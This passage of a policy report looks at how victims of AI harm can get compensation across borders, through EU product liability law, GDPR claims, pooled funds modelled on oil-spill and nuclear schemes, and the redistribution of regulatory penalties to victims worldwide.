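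She could also claim from someone in the EU. If the manufacturer is based elsewhere, its importer is liable alongside it, and so is its authorised representative, a person in the EU whom it has appointed in writing to carry out certain tasks. If it has neither, a company that handles warehousing and delivery can be liable. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that makes the product look like its own.

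These rules work better for a boxed medical device than for a chatbot that a Californian company sells directly from its website, with no importer or warehouse. The AI Act normally requires non-EU developers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative in the EU, who might count as an authorised representative. But a company that ignores European law, as Clearview has done, may not appoint one.

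Open-source software can leave a similar gap because the directive excludes it when it is supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product. If a German firm sold a medical chatbot based on a model that volunteers had released, patients could claim from the firm but not the volunteers.

### Harms the directive leaves out

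The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of private data such as family photos. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. Ana could not use it to recover her $40 from the budgeting app. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake would have to prove that she had developed a recognised condition such as depression and that the image generator was defective.

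Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to classify. Under the recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice applied the old law to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. One reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's advice is like the column's. The better view is probably that software is itself defective if it generates dangerous answers, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new directive.

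Victims' rights will also depend on where they live, at least for a while. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Germany's Bundestag passed its bill in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A victim generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has written it into national law, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

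### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The AI Act does not fill these gaps. Regulators can fine companies that break it, but it gives victims no right to damages. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the act for the European Parliament, made this criticism.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have covered discrimination and invasion of privacy, which the product liability rules leave out. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had broken certain legal duties, courts could also have presumed that its fault caused the AI system's harmful output.

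The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In a debate in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the centre-right member Arba Kokalari dismissing demands for more regulation. The Commission said in the same debate that national governments had been very reluctant to agree to the directive, so it seems unlikely to be revived soon.

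Although its loss matters, the proposal would not have made these claims easy. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, described the obstacles facing a woman rejected by a biased CV-screening tool. She might never learn that the employer had used AI. If she did, she would have to work out which company to sue, obtain a court order for documents written for technical specialists, and pay an expert to interpret them.

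### A job applicant rejected by an AI tool

Claire, who lives in Lyon, applies for a job at a French hotel chain. An AI tool made by a Californian company gives her a low score, and the chain rejects her. Two years later the tool's maker pays an American regulator a $5 million penalty without admitting liability. The regulator had alleged that the tool marked down people with gaps in their work history, which particularly affected mothers. Claire had taken two long breaks to look after her children.

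She can easily sue the hotel chain in France. The GDPR also lets her sue the Californian company where she lives, if the regulation covers what the company did with her data. If it doesn't, an unusually broad French rule lets people living in France sue companies from outside the EU in French courts. An American court might not enforce a judgment based only on that rule, so the hotel chain is the safer defendant.

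French discrimination law would govern her claim against the chain, because the job was in France. For a discrimination claim against the toolmaker, EU rules generally point to the law of the country where the damage occurred, which is also France. The GDPR applies directly to the use of her data. The Product Liability Directive does not cover her claim, because she suffered discrimination and lost pay, not an injury.

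The GDPR restricts important decisions that a computer makes on its own. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be such a decision if others rely on it heavily. If the hotel chain rejected everyone with a low score, Claire could use this ruling against the toolmaker, provided the toolmaker was responsible for the scoring rather than following the chain's instructions. The chain may say that a manager made the final choice. But the legal scholar Botero Arcila warns in *AI Liability in Europe* that people who supervise AI systems often defer to them, so Claire should ask how often the manager overruled the tool.

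She can't yet rely on the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a law in force since July postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Claire first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination. If she does, the chain must show that it had another reason for rejecting her. The American settlement is one fact she can use, but it is weak evidence on its own because the chain may have used a different version of the tool. She can ask the chain how the tool used her data, and the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand. If the chain refuses to give her any information, the court may count the refusal against it. The Court of Justice held this in 2012 in the case of Galina Meister, an engineer whom a German company had twice rejected.

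The best evidence would be the toolmaker's own tests of how the tool scored people with career breaks. Claire could ask a federal court in California for these tests under § 1782. Her request would be stronger if she sued only the hotel chain, because a French court can't easily order disclosure from an American company that isn't a party to the case.

Even if Claire proves discrimination, she might not have got the job without it. French courts can compensate a lost chance in proportion to how likely it was. If she lost €12,000 in pay before finding similar work and had a one in four chance of being hired, she would receive €3,000, plus compensation for distress. Hiring a Californian lawyer to obtain the tests could cost more than that, unless other rejected applicants shared the expense.

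Claire still has time to sue for discrimination. French law gives her five years from when the discrimination came to light, and a court might count from when she learned of the American case. Germany's equality act of 2006 gave rejected applicants only two months, normally counted from the rejection, to claim compensation from the employer. An applicant in Hamburg who waited for the American regulator to finish would probably have lost her claim almost two years earlier.

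## Pooled compensation funds for harm that crosses borders

A claim like Claire's works only if the victim can identify the company, bring it before a court and collect the money. Clearview has too little money to pay everyone it might owe. If someone makes a sexual deepfake with free software and posts it anonymously, the victim may never learn whom to sue.

A pooled fund can still pay these people because, unlike the Western Union fund, it does not depend on a prosecutor first getting money from the wrongdoer. Countries have already set up international schemes for oil spills, nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries.

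### Oil spills: the shipowner pays first, then the oil buyers

Under two treaties from 1992, the owner of a tanker has to pay for pollution damage even if nobody on the ship was at fault, and must normally carry insurance for it. In return, the owner's liability is capped according to the ship's size. If the owner's payment is not enough, victims can claim compensation from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, an intergovernmental organisation in London. The Funds' *Claims Information Pack* gives the caps in special drawing rights (SDR), an international unit worth about $1.40 at the pack's exchange rate.

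| Layer | Who pays | Ceiling for one spill |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The ship's insurer | From 4.51 million SDR ($6.3 million) for a small ship to about 90 million SDR ($125 million) for the largest |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil in the 123 member states | 203 million SDR ($284 million), including the shipowner's payment |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil in the 34 states that have also joined this fund | 750 million SDR (about $1.05 billion), including the other two layers |

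A company contributes if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. According to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the funds have paid £823 million since 1978 and dealt with more than 150 spills. By the end of 2025, the Supplementary Fund had never had to pay.

A spill off Tobago in February 2024 shows how the system works when the polluter disappears. The barge *Gulfstream* capsized and leaked thousands of tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. In May 2024 Angola arrested the *Solo Creed*, the tug that had been towing the barge, for entering restricted zones around oil fields, but the tug escaped six months later. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund had paid about $6.5 million to people and organisations with losses from the spill. No company in Trinidad and Tobago had received any contributing oil in 2024, so buyers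 in countries such as India and Japan in effect paid for this compensation.

The fund can also handle large numbers of small claims. After the tanker *Princess Empress* sank in the Philippines in 2023, the fund and the ship's insurer opened a local claims office. By the end of 2025, 36,873 claims had led to a payment, most of them from the fishing industry. The fund had paid about 2.4 billion pesos (roughly $40 million), around six times the legal limit on liability for the owner of such a small ship.

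Victims qualify based on where the oil does damage, regardless of their nationality or where the ship came from. When a collision in Singapore in 2024 sent oil from the *Marine Honour* towards Malaysia, 137 Malaysian fishers together claimed about $150,000 from the same fund as the victims in Singapore. The fund hired experts from a Malaysian university to visit them and assess their losses. Malaysia is a member state, but Indonesia, across the strait, is only an observer. The fund could not have paid Indonesian fishers if the oil had drifted there instead.

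The system relies on governments to report which companies receive oil, and 30 member states had not submitted all their reports at the end of 2025. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are two years overdue, the fund delays compensation to that state's government, but private victims there can still collect.

A bigger threat is the growing number of old, uninsured tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions. If their owners pay nothing, the fund must also cover the first layer of compensation. Several governments raised this risk at a meeting in November 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

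### Nuclear accidents: one operator and one court

The nuclear treaties make it easier for victims to know whom to sue. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault. Tran notes that this applies even if terrorists caused the accident. Under this arrangement, known as channelling, lawyers cannot bring a supplier into the case, so victims do not have to work out whether a supplier's faulty valve was to blame.

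Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, only the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened, can hear the claims, and the other member states must enforce that country's judgments. The Convention forbids discrimination based on nationality, domicile or residence. If an accident at a French reactor contaminated a Belgian farm, the farmer would have to sue in France, but on the same terms as a French farmer. She would not face the arguments about jurisdiction and recognition that make a foreign class action uncertain.

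The Paris system has three layers of funding. The operator must have cover for at least €700 million, the country where the plant is located adds €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. The Vienna Convention leaves more of this to each state. Under the updated Paris rules, victims have ten years to claim for property damage and thirty years to claim for injuries, because cancer can take decades to appear.

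No major accident has tested either convention, so there are no payments to compare with those for oil. The Soviet Union had joined neither treaty when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it did not compensate farmers abroad who had to destroy their crops. Insurers paid about $71 million under an American law for the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Japan was also outside the treaties when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011. With government support, the operator has since paid victims more than ¥10 trillion, over eighty times the ¥120 billion of cover that Japanese law required. An accident on that scale in Europe would quickly use up the €1.5 billion available under the Paris system.

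### Covid-19 vaccines: a fund that hardly anyone used

COVAX, the international programme that supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, set up a compensation fund in 2021 for people in 92 countries and territories. Donors financed it through a levy on each dose. The scheme had $150 million available (European Pharmaceutical Review, *$150 million made available for COVID-19 vaccine adverse event compensation scheme*).

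Applicants to the COVAX fund must prove that the vaccine was the most likely cause of a death or permanent injury, but not that anyone made a mistake. They must choose between the fund and a lawsuit, according to the University of Oxford's *COVAX (WHO) Covid Vaccine NFCS*. Citizens, residents and refugees can all apply. The fund will accept applications until 30 June 2027 at the latest, but covers only vaccines that COVAX had earmarked for delivery by June 2023.

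According to WHO's *COVAX No-Fault Compensation Program*, the fund multiplies a country's economic output per person by twelve, and then by a factor between 0.1 and 1.5 that depends on the injury. In a country with an output of $2,000 per person, the family of someone who died would receive $24,000, and a person with the most severe disabilities would receive $36,000. In a country with an output of $500 per person, the family would receive $6,000. Like the Clearview settlement, the fund therefore pays different amounts for the same injury depending on where the victim lives. It also pays $100 for each day in hospital, up to 60 days, and this amount is the same in every country.

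COVAX delivered 1.75 billion doses, but its compensation fund had received 172 applications or enquiries by 31 May 2024, according to the University of Oxford's *NFCS KPI Summary* (2024). Only 23 clearly concerned a COVAX vaccine. The fund had accepted fewer than one claim per billion doses, compared with about 106 per million doses in New Zealand's national scheme, and it published no figures for its payments. The researchers understood that two similar funds, run by the African Union's vaccine programme and UNICEF, had received no claims.

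The rules explain part of the difference, because COVAX excludes temporary injuries, which some national schemes cover. But many people probably never heard of the fund, as COVAX left publicity to national governments. *NFCS for Vaccine injuries* (Gyurko, Uberti and Macleod, 2026), a study with pharmaceutical industry funding, found contradictory reports in Jamaica about the African Union's fund. One newspaper reported that Jamaicans could get compensation, and a week later another reported that no such programme existed. Jamaica had joined the fund two months earlier.

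Estonia made claiming much easier. People log in to the national health website and click a button, and the scheme looks up their vaccination and medical records. The scheme had received more than 1,250 claims by the end of 2022, in a country of about 1.3 million people. In most countries, an AI fund could not rely on a national database like this, and many victims would have no medical record of what happened to them.

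A fund can also receive more claims than it can process. The American scheme for injuries from vaccines and other emergency medical products had four staff when the pandemic began, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that people had filed 14,760 claims by 1 June 2026. Officials had decided 8,004 of them and paid 90.

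### Proposals for AI insurance and compensation funds

The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for robots in 2017. In 2020 it called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI systems, with ceilings of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses, but opposed a compensation fund that used public money. The EU adopted neither plan. More recently, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance, according to a *Financial Times* report that Tran cites.

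Tran argues that AI needs several layers of protection and suggests the nuclear model as a starting point, with private insurers paying first, national funds next and a group of states last. Tran does not propose a specific fund. Insurers have already begun to sell policies for chatbot errors, and private insurance should work for accidents with a clear victim and a limited loss, at least in countries with a developed insurance market. Elsewhere, a victim might need an international fund.

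Deciding which company should be responsible is harder. A nuclear operator runs an expensive plant and can control what happens there. The Southeast Asian firm in Tran's medical chatbot example may be a start-up that could not pay for one serious injury, while the American developer of the underlying model may not know that the chatbot exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses the case for placing liability on the developers of the most advanced models. Such liability would give patients a defendant with money, but it might discourage developers from releasing models for others to use freely.

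Other proposals are narrower and probably easier to carry out. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) recommends insurance for people who receive wrong advice from an AI legal service. The insurer would check whether the error fell into an agreed category, assess the loss and pay without a lawsuit. This would suit someone who turned to AI because she could not afford a lawyer.

An international AI fund could operate without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The United States has not joined the oil funds, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The funds can operate without them because they charge the companies that receive oil, not the ones that ship it. Countries could likewise charge large businesses that buy AI services within their borders. If those businesses spent €50 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise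 €50 million.

### Which AI harms a fund could handle

An oil spill happens in a particular place, and experts can estimate how many fish a village would otherwise have caught. The oil also has a physical source. The *Gulfstream* victims did not need to know who owned the barge, but it was clear that the oil came from a ship. Many AI harms have no location, no obvious price and no visible link to an AI system. Others are much easier to check:

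| Harm | How easy it is to check | Could a fund pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from an AI system that sets insulin doses | Hospital records show the injury, and the device may have a log | Yes |
| Lost court case after wrong advice from an AI legal service | The victim can save the conversation, and the loss is often a definite sum | Yes, though ordinary insurance may be enough |
| Money sent to a fraudster who used a cloned voice | Bank records show the loss, but the victim may have no recording of the call | Only if it accepts weak proof that AI was involved |
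| Sexual deepfake by an unknown person | The victim has the image but may not know which system made it | Yes, with fixed payments |
| Face copied into Clearview's database | Only the company can confirm it, and millions of people have the same claim | Not usefully |
| Rejection by a biased hiring tool | One applicant can't tell bias from bad luck | Only after an authority or court has found bias |
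| Fake news that misleads voters | Nobody can say who lost what | No |

The case for a new fund is probably strongest for deepfakes, because the person responsible is often anonymous. The fund could determine eligibility by the victim's country of residence instead of the location of a spill, and pay on a fixed scale instead of measuring each loss. At €2,500 each, the €50 million levy would cover 20,000 people a year, before costs.

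False claims would be a problem, since anyone can make a fake image of themselves in a few minutes. The oil fund and the insurer, which rejected 3,503 claims over the *Princess Empress* spill, could send experts to study the local fisheries when assessing claims. A deepfake fund might have to require a police report or evidence that the image had spread, which some genuine victims would find hard to provide.

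The Clearview example fails for a different reason. Paying €100 to each of 10 million Europeans would cost €1 billion, several times what the company was worth in 2024. Other AI companies or their customers would have to pay that, and Clearview would still have the photographs.

### Would a fund make companies careless?

The main objection to pooled funds is that companies may take less care if others share the cost of their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose ten AI developers of equal size finance a fund through a flat levy, and one of them sells a product that causes $10 million of harm. Each developer pays $1 million. The careless one could have prevented the harm by spending $5 million on testing, but it had no financial reason to do so.

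The fund can restore that reason by recovering money from the company at fault. If it gets $8 million back, the ten developers share the remaining $2 million, and the careless one pays $8.2 million in total. The $5 million of testing would then have been worthwhile. Victims do not have to wait, because the fund pays them before it pursues the company.

A fund cannot recover its payouts from a company that has vanished or gone bankrupt, and victims most need a fund in those cases. The fund could charge risky companies more from the start, as car insurers do with bad drivers. But insurers have decades of records on car crashes and far fewer on AI accidents, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. If the levy rises with each reported incident, companies also have a reason to hide them.

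The oil funds do not adjust their levy for risk, so a company that receives oil from a badly maintained tanker pays the same per tonne as one that uses a safe ship. The pressure to be careful comes mainly from the first layer of compensation, where the shipowner is liable and its insurer can charge more for a dangerous ship. An AI fund could work in the same way if developers had to carry insurance that paid before the fund did. But *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone risks moral hazard unless a company's liability depends on how well it checks and controls its AI agents.

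Tran adds a separate objection to public money. Governments backed vaccine funds because vaccination protects everyone, but most AI products are commercial, so taxpayers could cover the losses while companies kept the profits. Tran finds public backing easier to justify where a government uses the AI system or helped to develop it. An industry levy avoids most of this problem, although companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

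## What a workable remedy for AI harm victims would look like

A pooled fund is most useful when nobody can identify the company responsible or collect from it. When an authority has already penalised a company that can pay, a more direct remedy is to send the penalty money to the people the company harmed, wherever they live. No country has a system that does this reliably, but most of the parts of such a system already exist somewhere.

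### Dividing a $300 million penalty

An AI company has $400 million. An authority in its home country penalises it $300 million for conduct that cost 10 million people $100 each. Three million of them live in that country and 7 million abroad. Running a redress fund costs 10 percent of the penalty, which leaves $270 million for victims.

| Use of the penalty | Payment if every victim collects | Payment if 10 percent of victims apply |
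|---|---|---|
| Treasury keeps it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fund for residents only | $90 | $900 |
| Worldwide fund | $27 | $270 |

If the treasury keeps the penalty, victims can still sue for the company's other $100 million, but that comes to only $10 each before legal costs. A residents-only fund covers most of residents' losses but none of the losses abroad. A worldwide fund treats all 10 million people alike, but each resident gets $63 less.

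The 10 percent column is realistic when people have to apply for compensation. The FTC's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined 149 American consumer settlements. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the median claims rate was 9 percent and the weighted average was 4 percent.

Payments of $900 and $270 exceed the $100 loss, so a fund meant only to compensate people would cap payments at $100. With that cap, the worldwide fund would pay $100 million to its 1 million applicants and leave $170 million for the treasury, compared with $240 million under a residents-only fund. Residents who applied would get their full $100 either way, so the treasury would bear the cost of including people abroad. Residents would receive less than $100 only if more than 27 percent of all victims applied.

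But nine out of ten victims would still get nothing. If the company's records identify every victim, the fund can instead send $27 to all 10 million without waiting for applications. The 9 million who would not have applied each gain $27, and the 1 million who would have applied each get $73 less. Most of those who gain never saw the notice, couldn't read it or didn't think the form was worth their time.

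### Paying people from company records

Amazon has made automatic payments on a large scale. In 2025 it agreed to refund $1.5 billion to customers it had allegedly enrolled in its Prime subscription without consent or prevented from cancelling, and to pay a separate $1 billion penalty. AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* puts the number of affected customers at about 35 million. Amazon first paid up to $51 automatically to people who had signed up through the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year. Others had to apply by July 2026.

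In September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced additional payments under a revised order. These payments are automatic, the maximum is now $200, and customers qualify if they used no more than 20 benefits in a year. The FTC said Amazon had already refunded over $845 million. Records of Prime use serve as rough evidence of who had not wanted the subscription, so customers don't have to prove what they intended years ago.

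The order also makes it harder for Amazon to save money if few customers collect refunds. If payments miss a set threshold by February 2027, Amazon must send another $149 to customers who received $51 in the first round. Amazon also pays for an independent supervisor to monitor the refunds. The order covers only customers in the United States, but a company that can find American customers through their accounts can usually find customers abroad the same way.

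In 17 cases where the FTC finished a first round of automatic payments based on company data in 2024, an average of 81 percent of recipients collected the money. If 81 percent of the 10 million people in the example collected their $27, about $51 million would remain. A second round could give each person who collected the first payment another $6.

A regulator can ask for automatic payment in any settlement that includes refunds. Companies that expect few people to apply for refunds will resist it, and customers may not want a foreign administrator to have their names and bank details. The Amazon arrangement reduces the privacy problem because Amazon already has the data and makes the payments itself.

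### Eligibility by harm and compensation before penalties

A worldwide fund's first rule would be that anyone harmed by the conduct can qualify, regardless of nationality or address. The FTC did this with Fashion Nova, an American online clothing shop that failed to give customers a proper chance to cancel late orders. The FTC says it sent customers more than $6.5 million, including over $500,000 to people in 169 other countries. The average was only about $3,000 per country, so even small amounts can be worth sending. The FTC can seek restitution for people abroad, but a regulator without that power would need legislation. Residents have a reason to object, because they would otherwise share the money among themselves.

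When a company can't pay everyone, who gets paid first matters as much as who is eligible. Under section 79B of Australia's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Cth)*, a court that considers both a penalty and compensation appropriate must prefer compensation if the company can't afford both. The section refers to "a person who has suffered loss or damage" and does not mention where that person lives. It helps only if someone has asked the court for compensation, which people abroad rarely do.

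In the example, the victims' losses total $1 billion. A court that put compensation first could pay victims the company's whole $400 million instead of $300 million, so each would get $36 instead of $27. The treasury would get nothing, and the company would probably close. Finance ministries would object to losing the revenue, and some people would object that the company had escaped punishment.

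To compensate victims without a court fight, a British proposal by the lawyers Edward Garnier and Sam Tate would let a company guilty of foreign bribery pay the affected country early and deduct the money from its fine. If the company did not pay, the fine could rise by a similar amount. Spotlight on Corruption's *Compensating the overseas victims of corruption* (2024) records how officials, lawyers and campaigners debated the idea. Some worried that companies would negotiate with the same officials who had taken the bribes. Others wanted judges to treat the payment as a reason for leniency rather than deduct the full amount from the fine. The worry about corrupt officials is smaller for AI harm, because the company could usually pay individuals directly.

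If a company has good prospects but little cash, victims could take a stake in it, as the Clearview settlement proposed. Schaack, in *Injury Equity*, recommends that courts start from a presumption against such deals, examine the forecasts closely and require protection for the stake's value. The appeal judges in the Clearview case were intrigued by her idea of a market where class members could sell their shares to one another, so that someone who did not want to profit from facial recognition could take cash. A stake still makes sense only as a last resort, because a victim abroad would find it even harder than an American to judge its value.

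### Representation and releases

In the example's worldwide fund, adding $7 to each resident's payment takes $3 from each person abroad. People abroad therefore need their own representative, with a separate lawyer, before anyone divides the money.

The ruling that set aside the Northern District of Illinois settlement with Clearview supports this and suggests a way to keep it manageable. The judges saw no need for a separate representative for each state within the group with the weakest claims, because all its members wanted the group's share to be as large as possible. By the same reasoning, one representative could speak for people in fifty countries if their claims were about equally strong. People in a country whose law gave unusually generous damages might need their own representative. Companies and lead lawyers would object that more negotiators make a deal slower and more expensive.

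That ruling concerns class actions, and a regulator's settlement has no class representatives. Participants in the Spotlight on Corruption discussion suggested a victims' coordinator, independent of the prosecuting authority, who would gather victims' views and oversee payments. Britain's experience suggests that a promise to consider victims is not enough. Spotlight on Corruption reports that campaigners identified more than 33,000 potential victims during the Serious Fraud Office's investigation of the mining company ENRC, but none was formally recognised as a victim in the proceedings.

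A release should bind people abroad only if they received notice they could understand and a real offer of payment. A $27 refund that appears unannounced on a card statement doesn't meet that test, because the customer hasn't agreed to anything. The SEC's fund for Shell investors paid people without asking for a release. If a customer later won her full $100 in court, the company could deduct the $27 it had already paid.

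Companies would object to paying people who could still sue them. In the Clearview case, the judges were willing to allow a release that covered even privacy claims nobody had pleaded. One compromise would be to pay separately for a release. The company in the example could refund $27 to everyone without conditions, then offer another $10 to anyone who signed a release. The extra payments would cost at most the $100 million it had left. Someone with a serious claim could take only the $27 and keep the right to sue.

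### A file of findings and more time to use it

Claimants in other countries need to know what the authority found, even if the company admits no liability. The settlement should include a public file that states which versions of the AI system were at fault, when and where the company offered them, roughly how many people they affected in each country, and what the company's tests showed. The company could remove trade secrets, but not the test results.

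American prosecutors already do part of this, often requiring a company to accept a detailed statement of facts and promise not to contradict it in public, as Boeing did in 2021. A regulator could ask for the same promise, and a claimant in Spain could then hold the company to those facts. Spain would have to change its law or join a treaty to give the file a set weight in its courts. Companies would object that such a file invites lawsuits, and some would refuse to settle. The regulator would then have to prove its case, which would take longer and might fail.

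Even when regulators cooperate, victims still need a public version of the evidence. After hackers stole data from the dating site Ashley Madison in 2015, the American, Canadian and Australian regulators shared confidential evidence with one another, and each reached a settlement with the site's operators. Users in more than 46 countries could not get that evidence for their own lawsuits.

Access to an investigation file doesn't help victims whose deadline to sue has passed. In EU competition law, the time limit for suing stops while an EU or national competition authority investigates, and starts again no earlier than a year after the authority's decision becomes final or the case otherwise ends. Other laws could adopt the same pause and apply it to foreign investigations. A job applicant in Germany would then not lose a claim to the two-month deadline while an American regulator was still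 investigating. Companies and their insurers would object to years of uncertainty, so the pause should have an upper limit, perhaps ten years. Until legislators act, a regulator could require the company to promise in the settlement not to rely on deadlines that expired during the investigation.

### Fixed sums for harm without a price

British criminal courts tend to compensate only losses that are easy to establish. As participants in the Spotlight on Corruption discussion pointed out, this means that the more widespread and complicated the corruption, the less likely its victims are to get anything. Most AI cases would also be complicated.

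One way around the problem, from the same discussion, is to decide how much the company pays separately from how much each victim receives, since only the second has to involve individuals. British courts already calculate the gross profit from bribery when they set a fine for it. A court could base the total compensation on that figure, and an administrator could then divide the money according to a fixed scale.

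Britain's scheme for victims of violent crime pays a set amount for each type of injury. An AI fund might pay $500 for a wrongful automated decision and $2,500 for a sexual deepfake, with more for people who can prove a larger loss. Fixed sums are too low for some victims and too high for others, but nobody has to describe their distress to a stranger in a second language. A regulator can include a scale of fixed payments in a negotiated fund, but courts would usually need legislation to award them.

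### Security from foreign providers

A remedy won't work if a foreign AI provider ignores the country's authorities and keeps its money elsewhere. The country could require foreign providers to appoint a local representative and to hold insurance or a deposit that victims could claim against. Tanker owners are similarly required to carry insurance for oil spills.

The representative needs access to money as well as an address, because a representative without liability or funds can mainly just receive letters. The GDPR already requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, and British law has a similar rule. But in 2021 the High Court in London held that a claimant could not sue a representative for the foreign company's own breaches.

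The size of the deposit is hard to set. A $10 million deposit would come to $1.43 for each of the 7 million people abroad in the example. Compensating them in full would take $700 million, more than the company has. Insurance would cost less, but an insurer might refuse to cover an untested product or charge more than a small developer could pay. Start-ups would object, and other governments might call the requirement a trade barrier. It could also lead some companies to leave small or poor countries, whose residents would then lose useful services.

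### Applying the design to three harms

Lucía teaches in Lima and has never used an AI image generator. A former colleague uses one to make a sexual image of her. The authority in the AI company's home country later penalises the company for allowing such images. Lucía qualifies for the fund because she was harmed, even though she was never a customer.

The company has no account in Lucía's name, so she has to come forward, but she should not have to send the image to strangers to prove her claim. StopNCII, a service run by a British charity, creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on the victim's own device, and platforms can use the fingerprint to find copies. An AI company could compare such a fingerprint with its records of generated images. If it found a match, it could delete the image, and Lucía would get $2,500 and could still sue the colleague.

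The $270 million fund could make 108,000 payments of $2,500. If 300,000 people qualified, each would receive $900. The design fails completely if the colleague used a model he had downloaded to his own computer, because no company would have a record of the image. Lucía would then need a pooled fund.

The file would help Claire, the job applicant in Lyon, more than the fund would. The hiring tool's maker paid a $5 million penalty. If the tool had wrongly marked down 90,000 people, each would get $50 after costs. But the file would show whether the hotel chain had used the faulty version, which the settlement alone did not. She could use that evidence in her French discrimination case without first paying a Californian lawyer to get the toolmaker's tests.

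The toolmaker may be able to work out whom the fault affected. If it kept the old software and the applications, it could remove the rule that penalised career breaks, rescore the applications and see whose results improved. It would then have to ask employers to forward the notice, because they have the applicants' current addresses. This method avoids paying people who scored low for other reasons, such as unsuitable qualifications.

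The penalty imposed abroad can't establish that Claire would have got the job. A fund could pay her a fixed sum for the unfair assessment, but a French court would still have to decide on compensation for the lost chance.

The design works best for Ana, because the budgeting app company can refund the $40 to her card. All 400,000 subscribers abroad could get full refunds for $16 million, before costs, without reading a notice or giving up a claim. If they had to apply and 10 percent did, only 40,000 would be paid.

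Some cards will have expired, and subscribers who paid through an app store may be the store's customers rather than the company's, in which case the store would have to pass on their refunds. If the company had spent the money and gone bankrupt, Ana could learn from good records how much she had lost, but she could not recover it.

This design works only if at least one authority acts against the company and can collect. It would not have made Clearview pay its European fines, and the threat of losing European customers puts little pressure on Clearview, whose customers are American government agencies. It also doesn't help people harmed by conduct that the company's home country permits, unless another country with power over the company acts.

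### Objections to paying victims abroad

Regulators serve their own public, so a voter may reasonably ask why an American agency should collect money for Brazilians. The FTC says that acting against companies that cheat people abroad protects the reputation of the American market and encourages foreign authorities to help Americans. In 2009 it sued a Californian electronics seller that had posed as a British company and dealt only with British customers. Foreign authorities have also acted in cases with American victims. In 2014 Spanish police arrested 84 Western Union agents after American and Canadian authorities passed on complaints about a scam whose victims, according to the FTC, lived mostly in the United States and Canada.

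Neither example proves that refunds abroad produce help at home, because the agencies might have cooperated anyway. Deterrence is a stronger argument for these refunds. If the company in the example earned $100 from each victim and had to repay only residents, it would keep $700 million from people abroad. It could then treat the penalty at home as a business expense.

The objection is more convincing when the penalty reflects only domestic harm. If the authority calculated the $300 million from domestic sales, residents have a good claim to be paid first, and other countries should pursue the company on behalf of their own people. If it used worldwide profits, some of the money came from people abroad, and keeping it all for residents is much harder to defend.

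The cost of verifying claims is a practical problem, particularly if claimants must supply documents in dozens of languages. Strict checks also drive away honest people. According to JD Supra, a study by America's consumer finance regulator found that claims rates fell by nearly 90 percent when people had to supply documents. Checking claims against company records often works better. Even if including people abroad doubled the fund's running costs from 10 to 20 percent, the automatic payment would fall only from $27 to $24. For a small fund with unidentified victims in a hundred countries, however, the checks could cost more than the payments.

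Equal payments also have unequal effects, since $2,500 might cover a few weeks' rent in San Francisco and many months' in a poorer city. The fairest rule depends on the harm. The company should refund an overcharge in full, because it took the same $40 from everyone. Compensation for lost pay should match what the person would have earned. For a sexual deepfake, equal payments seem best, because paying less in poor countries would make it cheaper to harm people there, and a company might test risky products on them first. However, payments that are large relative to local wages may attract false claims.

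The last objection is that some victims would be paid twice. It would be fairer to subtract what they have already received for the same loss than to exclude them altogether, as the Australian Cambridge Analytica programme could. If Ana lost $40 and had received $10 from one fund, a second would pay her no more than $30. The company can check this most easily, because it knows whom it has paid. A fund that relied on applicants' declarations would miss some duplicates, but for losses of $40, catching them would probably cost more than accepting them.

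### What a regulator could do now

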